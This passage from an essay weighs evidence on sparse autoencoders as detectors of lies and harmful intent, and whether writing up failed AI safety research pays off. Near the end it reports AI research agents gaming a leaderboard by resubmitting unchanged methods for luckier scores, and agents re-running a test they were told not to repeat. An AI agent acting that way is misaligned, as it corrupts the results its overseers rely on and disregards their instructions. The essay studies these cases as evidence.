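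Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached their decision to reduce work on SAEs in a similar way. They called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They made the decision because several projects had failed on different tasks, SAEs had known flaws, and the successes mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. They thought the field had put too much effort into SAEs, but they did not consider SAEs useless or say that everyone should stop working on them.

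### What the failed detectors show about interpretability

Sam Marks thought the experiments were less informative about SAEs than about interpretability, the wider effort to understand what happens inside neural networks. He argued that even an SAE that split a network's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better detector. He thought the experiments tested whether detectors generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would.

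He also proposed a way to interpret wins by simple methods. If the winning method doesn't use what people understand about the network, then interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task than people thought. He counts linear probes among these methods when researchers use them only to classify examples. If the winning method is itself a form of interpretability, the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to that method.

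A reader persuaded by Marks would think that poor detectors were quite likely even if SAEs are broadly useful. Suppose this reader thinks that, if the claim is true, the results from Kantamneni and colleagues had a 75% chance of occurring instead of 40%. Their estimate that the claim is true then falls only from 40% to 36%. The two readers agree about the experimental results but disagree about one probability. However, the reader persuaded by Marks should also lower their estimate of how useful interpretability is in general. A funder who shares this view might move money away from interpretability for tasks like these, while one who blames SAEs might move it to other interpretability methods.

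A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAE results slightly worse than the probe's would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. The team member also said that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. Another researcher who had worked on the experiment said that they had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, much as Marks recommended.

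One of the experiments in the post is less open to his objection. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the network's activity. These probes could use everything the SAEs had preserved, instead of having to rely on a few features. They scored almost the same as probes on the original activity on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data. This suggests that the SAEs had lost information the detector needed, which is a problem with SAEs and not with interpretability in general. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from this loss.

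Marks would regard a different experiment as a fair test, one in which people read the descriptions of the features and choose which ones a classifier may use. He had worked on such a method for removing gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's jobs from short biographies. The method needs no examples that separate gender from occupation. But he accepted that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. He also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's internals had good reason to be disappointed.

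### Comparisons with random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned the standard measures that had made SAEs look promising. They first created artificial data from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found them. In the more realistic of two versions, some features appeared much more often than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in this data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none.

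The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of the SAEs random or close to random. If the standard measures detect meaningful features, normal SAEs should score much higher than these restricted ones.

| Measure | Restricted SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Features that another model can explain | 0.87 | 0.90 |
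| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of these comparisons were only partly random. The best reconstruction score came from an SAE whose features started random but could change to a limited extent during training. Versions with completely fixed parts scored only about 0.6 on reconstruction and were also worse at changing facts. Even so, an SAE can clearly score well without having learned most of what its scores seem to show.

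*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a related problem with SAEs trained on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many cases, the features seemed about as easy to explain as those from trained models, and the reconstructions were about as accurate.

Unlike another failed application, these results weaken evidence that readers had already counted in favour of SAEs. The reader in the example had doubled the odds because of good scores on the standard measures. If those scores now justify raising the odds by only a fifth, the reader should multiply the current odds by 1.2/2, or 0.6. Someone who had never trusted the measures should hardly change their estimate. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs altogether.

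### Where this leaves the estimate

Some evidence is positive. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one SAE feature was better than the baseline at judging sentences that a grammar dataset had mislabelled. Smith and colleagues mention promising uses in auditing models and in removing knowledge from image generators. They also point to Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that reduces some known flaws. TopK performed strongly on artificial data, which suggests that design choice can matter a great deal.

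Narrow successes like these should raise the estimate only a little. Many people are looking for uses for SAEs and are likely to report the ones that work, so some successes would appear even if SAEs were not broadly useful. If the chance of seeing them is 95% when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, the odds rise by about a fifth. Beating a strong baseline on an important task that researchers had chosen in advance would count for much more. If the chance of that is 50% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the odds rise fivefold.

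| Evidence | Reader who blames SAEs | Reader persuaded by Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets | 23% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind's harmful requests | 19% | 34% |
| Negative results on steering | 15% | 28% |
| Comparisons with random baselines | 9% | 19% |
| Narrow successes | 11% | 22% |
| A future win on an important task chosen in advance | 38% | 58% |

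No single failure brings either reader's estimate close to zero, and one convincing success would reverse most or all of the drop. The estimates apply only to the claim that SAEs will be broadly useful. The narrower claim that they help people explore unfamiliar data has held up better. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find that their harmless training requests included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, a difference that a detector could have exploited. Simple methods can find such problems too, but Subhash and Josh said that SAEs had made finding them considerably easier.

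Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main flaws or if they found an especially important and tractable research direction. They recommended less work on improving reconstruction scores and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. A funder with either reader's estimate could follow that advice by supporting fewer SAE projects and paying for a test on tasks that supporters such as Marks consider fair.

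## Whether reporting failures is worth its costs

Ines would need about two weeks to write a thorough report on her lie detector, and other people would have to check and read it. The report is worth writing if it saves more time than it takes.

### The break-even condition

In person-months, a report pays for itself if

*k* × *c* × (1 − *b*) > *w* + *v* + *n* × *t*.

The left side applies the earlier cost model to one report. It is the effort spent on *k* preventable repeats, at *c* person-months each, minus the share *b* that the later team would have recovered anyway. The right side is the time the author spends writing (*w*), reviewers spend checking (*v*), and *n* readers spend reading (*t* each).

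Suppose, for illustration, that a failure report prevents half a repeat on average, and that a repeat takes four person-months, 60% of which would be lost. The report then saves 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2 person-months. Writing it takes 0.5, which leaves a gain of 0.7. If a reviewer also spends two days on it and 60 people spend half an hour each reading it, reviewing takes another 0.1 and reading another 0.2, so the gain falls to 0.4. With these figures, reports break even if one in three prevents a repeat.

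With the low-case inputs from the earlier estimate, reporting would save only 0.18 person-months, or about four working days, so a two-week report would lose time overall. With the high-case inputs, it would save 4.8 person-months, which would justify almost any report.

Ines could instead spend one day on a note that lists what she tried, which SAE and baseline she used, and what scores she got. Suppose nobody reviews the note, it takes five minutes to read, and it prevents half as many repeats because some readers don't trust it.

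| Person-months (illustrative) | One-day note | Two-week report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Time saved | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Net gain** | **0.52** | **0.4** |

The note saves less work than the full report, but it is the better choice because it takes a tenth as much work to write. If it weren't convincing enough to prevent at least 0.2 repeats, the full report would be better.

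Failures can also differ widely from the average of half a repeat. Suppose two of ten failed projects tested obvious ideas that would each lead to two preventable repeats, and the other eight tested obscure ideas that would lead to one between them. Full reports on the two obvious ideas would take 1.6 person-months and save 9.6, while full reports on the other eight would take 6.4 and save 2.4. Researchers can't know these numbers in advance, but they can guess which ideas will occur to other people. Ines's idea was obvious, so her failure deserves a full report, but a note is enough for most others.

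Reports also correct a funder's view of an agenda, a benefit the break-even condition leaves out. In the earlier example, 20 of the agenda's 25 failures went unreported. Writing full reports on all 20 would take ten person-months, or $100,000 at $10,000 a month. If a mistaken view of the agenda wastes the equivalent of $500,000 a year, the reports are worth writing as long as they have at least a one in five chance of correcting it a year sooner. Notes that take a day each would cost only $10,000 in total and might work nearly as well, because the funder mainly needs to count the failures.

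### A register of planned experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher considers a more ambitious scheme, with a venue that deliberately accepts negative and neutral results and a register where researchers submit their plans before they start. Ideally, registered studies would be guaranteed publication, as registered reports are.

A register could prevent groups from duplicating each other's work at the same time, which a report of a finished project cannot do. If Ines and the university group had both registered their detectors in the same week, they could have found each other and divided the work. The register would also record each project's original aim. If Ines had later published only on her smaller question, readers could still have seen that she set out to detect lies.

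Scher expects the scheme to be expensive and hard to establish. It needs many researchers to take part, and it would miss private work. The people best qualified to review submissions may have better uses for their time, and authors might put effort into reports for a venue nobody respects. Low participation would be especially damaging. If the register covered only a tenth of projects, a newcomer who found no match in it would learn almost nothing about whether an approach had been tried, but the organisers would still have to build and staff it.

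Scher concludes that the full version "doesn't seem like a very good idea" and suggests two cheaper steps. Respected researchers could publicly encourage people to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Funders could also get part of the benefit of a register by publishing a one-line aim and a start date for each project whose grantee agrees, since grant applications already contain this information.

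### Weak attempts and poor reports

Several of Scher's worries apply to any kind of failure report. One is that a failed project provides almost no evidence if readers doubt the team's competence, so a venue would need a minimum standard. With the earlier illustrative numbers, one failure by an inexperienced team lowers belief in an idea only from 20% to 17%. But a high standard would shut out newcomers, whose failures other people are least likely to hear about.

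Authors can instead help readers judge the attempt. In perhaps a day, Ines could run her code on an easy task where SAEs are known to work, such as recognising French text. If it failed there too, her code would probably be at fault. If it succeeded, readers could take the failure on lies more seriously.

A weak attempt can also be useful without discouraging anyone. Suppose that an average of 0.5 later teams reuse Ines's dataset and code, and that each saves three weeks. The expected saving is about 0.4 person-months, which is far more time than a one-day note takes but less than a two-week report takes.

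Poor reports could also make good ones harder to find. Lee, who wants researchers to publish more failures, warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Formal review would keep many of them out, but it is expensive. The Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and Riedel are setting up, considers about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to pay reviewers. It compares this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical research paper costs to produce in the United States.

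A $3,000 review adds little to the cost of a successful paper. At $10,000 a month, though, it is equivalent to 0.3 person-months, so using it for a failure report instead of the two-day check in the example above would cut the net gain from 0.4 to 0.2 person-months. Only failures that many people are likely to repeat can justify such a review. For the rest, a standard opening that gives the idea, the outcome and the time spent would let readers dismiss an irrelevant report within a minute.

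### Discouraging good ideas

Reports could also put people off ideas that deserve another attempt. In the earlier illustration, a competent attempt after one failure by novices was worth five months and took four, so preventing it loses one month. The full report's net gain of 0.4 months would disappear if, for every ten reports, readers abandoned four worthwhile attempts as well as the five redundant ones, which would mean they were very bad at telling the two apart.

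The objection is much stronger for ideas that would be very valuable if they worked. If a working detector were worth 300 months instead of 60, the same competent attempt would be worth 25 months, and preventing it would lose 21 months. One such mistake in about 50 reports would cancel the gain from all of them. The loss is smaller if the discouraged team moves to something almost as valuable, which is likely if the agenda has many untested ideas but not if it has only one.

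The way authors write reports affects how often readers make this mistake. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a format that AI research agents use to share findings with one another. Each record separates the observed result from the proposed interpretation and includes the conditions tested and the remaining uncertainty. In Ines's report, the result would be that her detector did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar lies. Her interpretation might be that SAEs lose the necessary information. A reader could accept the result, reject the interpretation and try another SAE.

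### Following the same map

Scher also worries that people who read the same register will choose similar projects, either by copying popular ones or by following up on each other's work. But a register could instead make projects more varied, since newcomers who know which obvious ideas have failed don't have to start with them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. In the study, teams of five AI agents looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of language models. In one experiment on jailbreaks, some teams received five different ideas from human researchers, one for each agent, while others received a single idea to share. Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the methods the agents proposed into eight families and measured their variety on a scale from 0 bits (all methods in one family) to 3 bits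 (methods spread evenly across all eight).

Teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the experiment all teams were near 0.4 bits. But the agents could see a leaderboard of the best methods, so they may have been copying successes. They were also copies of the same model and had read the same survey of earlier work. The experiment shows how quickly a group with shared information can converge, but not that reports of failures cause that convergence.

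Across the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study, scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, so convergence did not obviously hurt the results either. This is less reassuring for alignment as a whole, because nobody has a score that shows whether the popular approach is the right one.

### Results that could help build dangerous systems

Some people in the field think that alignment researchers should keep nearly all their ideas and results private, or share them only with trusted colleagues. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a result will make AI safer or only more powerful. Far more people and money go into making AI powerful, so that work is likely to gain more from anything public. On this view, alignment research needs to finish first, and a result that speeds up both kinds of work can leave the world worse off.

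In support, *What just happened?* describes how researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, which contributed to ChatGPT, and how ChatGPT's launch then drew billions of dollars into AI. But the essay is mainly about what researchers built inside AI companies, and its example is a method that worked. Failed methods are usually less useful to a company that wants a more powerful model.

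Reports of failures can still do harm, though. One might describe a training method that failed to make a model honest but made it better at writing code. AI companies can also use these reports to avoid dead ends, just as alignment researchers can. Ines's result carries little of this risk, because the finding that a simple classifier works better than an SAE is mostly useful to people who want to monitor models.

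Critics of general secrecy reply that ideas that greatly improve AI are hard to come up with, and that busy researchers ignore most ideas that lack strong evidence. They add that people who are afraid to discuss their work think less clearly about it. These arguments don't rule out withholding particular results. A researcher who is unsure whether to publish a report could give it to a funder, whose grant reviewers could warn the next applicant without publishing anything.

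A register of research plans makes secrecy harder. Scher points out that if a researcher registers a plan and then publishes nothing, others may infer that the result was dangerous. If the register left out dangerous topics, a novice might notice the gaps and investigate them. Scher thinks this last argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear account of what the field is working on. Standalone notes about failures avoid both problems, since readers have no list of plans to compare them with.

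### What people have tried

The format that takes the least effort is a post that covers several failures at once. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, written by a researcher on sabbatical, covers some of the projects that had "failed fast", but only those that "still have something to say". This sensibly saves readers' time, but anyone trying to work out how often such projects fail would still want a line on each project left out.

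Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety also records some work that did not succeed. It lists this work alongside the rest of the agenda, which makes the record more useful to a newcomer than a separate post. But its editors are unlikely to find a failure that nobody has written about.

The Alignment Journal says that negative results are "in scope and we would like more of them". Its examples are impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain why they failed. If MIRI's staff could say exactly why one of their constructions failed, a paper about it might qualify.

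Ines's detector almost certainly would not meet the journal's standards. The editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. They reject without review interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model, and training techniques that authors judge mainly by performance. They also want each paper to be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. A report that might save one team four months next year does not meet that standard, even if it easily passes the break-even test.

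It is too early to say how many negative results the journal will attract. In early September 2026 it was taking submissions by invitation only and planned to open them to everyone in October. It generally requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, so a negative result should stay public even if the editors reject it.

Machine-learning conferences also host workshops for negative results, such as I Can't Believe It's Not Better. These workshops suit a careful experiment like Ines's better than the new journal does, but the author has to write a paper and wait for a deadline, and a four-month fellowship may be over by then.

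Small grants for write-ups would address that problem directly. Two weeks' pay at $10,000 a month comes to $5,000, and a fellowship programme could offer the two weeks as a paid extension. Scher proposes such grants but doesn't describe a funder that has tried them. A funder could test them by paying for reports on a random half of its failed projects, then asking later applicants which reports they had found and whether they had changed their plans as a result. Nobody seems to have collected that information for any of these formats, so it is unknown whether they have prevented any repeated work.

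### Searching failures with language models

Lee argues that failure reports are more worth writing now that language models can search them. A person might need weeks to read a few hundred reports, most of them irrelevant, while a model can read them in minutes and pick out the ones that resemble a new project. It can also match descriptions that use different words, which would help if Ines wrote about "deception features" and the students searched for "lie detection".

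In the example above, if reading took no time, the full report's net gain would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 person-months. Better search would raise it further if it led more teams to the right report. But writing takes 0.5 of the 0.8 person-months spent on the report, and a search tool would not reduce that.

Lee presents a conceptual argument and says it has no empirical validation. In one of Lee's two proposed experiments, language models would receive information about clinical trials and predict the outcomes, with and without records of related failures. Another condition would sort the failures by cause, to test whether Lee's three classes help. Better predictions would be encouraging, but they would not show that researchers change their plans when a model finds an earlier failure. To test that, someone could give teams ideas that others have already abandoned, let half the teams search a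 collection of failure reports, and count how many teams in each group still pursue the ideas.

The closest available evidence comes from AI agents that do research. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), one agent turns each failed attempt into a short structured record of what was tried, what happened, how widely the failure applies and what to do instead. Before starting an experiment, another agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason.

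On a set of scientific coding tasks, agents that retried without a failure record passed 31.6%, the same as on their first attempt. Agents given one failure record passed 36.8%. These percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, which would mean passes rose from 12 to 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A second test used equations for interacting waves. Wang built a collection of 58 records, 43 of them about failures, and then gave agents three new problems.

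| Records available to the agents | New problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

Records of successes helped less because a method that worked on one set of equations could break down on another, and the failure records showed where it would. Agents with the collection also solved two of four problems about a different system of equations, while agents without it solved none. These numbers are tiny, and the problems were not about alignment. The records also included recommendations, which may explain part of the gain.

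### When agents ignore the record

A written warning doesn't always prevent a repeat. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which AI agents ran more than 220 experiments to improve book recommendations at Amazon. In one of the two systems, agents were told that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that they should not test it again. They tested it at least six more times across several runs, and it failed each time. They tended to argue that the circumstances were different. Wang's rule that agents must give a reason for rejecting a record might not have stopped them, because they could easily come up with one.

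In the other system, agents lost about five of more than 60 experiments to settings already recorded as failures. Each experiment there took 9 to 19 hours and cost about 760 times as much as one in the cheaper system. Chandran and colleagues conclude that checking a plan before running it is worthwhile only when runs are expensive. When runs are cheap, agents can just run the experiment and undo the change if it fails.

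The same reasoning applies to people. A day spent searching for earlier failures is too long before a two-hour test, but it is little compared with a four-month project.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) likewise finds that agents propose things they have already tried, and suggests a memory shared across the whole run. It also points out that agents sometimes produce no result at all and that researchers hide this waste when they average only the successful runs, which means automated research can have a file-drawer problem too.

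### Shared logs in automated alignment research

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is the most direct test in alignment. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change this description after seeing the score. It then posted the result and the code to a forum, even when the method failed. Each agent also kept a file of what it had tried.

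The five agents in a team shared the forum so that they could build on each other's work instead of duplicating it. They were working in parallel on the same problem, whereas Ines's successors, a new team starting months later, would have needed a record of earlier failures.

To see whether the forum mattered, the researchers removed it, along with the leaderboard, in one run on models that agree with users' mistakes. The best of the first 150 scored methods closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with both in place, and 17.1% without them. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two did, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

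Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the forum reduced repetition. Agents without the forum also couldn't see which methods had worked for others, so copying a good method could explain the whole gain. The comparison measured only how well the best method performed, not how many times agents tried the same thing.

Other results suggest that agents still repeated some work despite the shared record. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method. These agents knew the earlier result but tried again because a luckier score would count as progress. In a week-long run on a larger model, 69 of 73 rejected submissions had made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The agents may have kept making the same mistake, or they may have been deliberately testing how close they could get to the limit.

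Logging costs very little in this setting. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute, while human researchers in the study received $150 an hour, and the agent already writes a description before every experiment. Someone could also use these descriptions to measure repetition directly, by counting near-identical methods in several runs with the forum and several without it, and checking how many had already failed.
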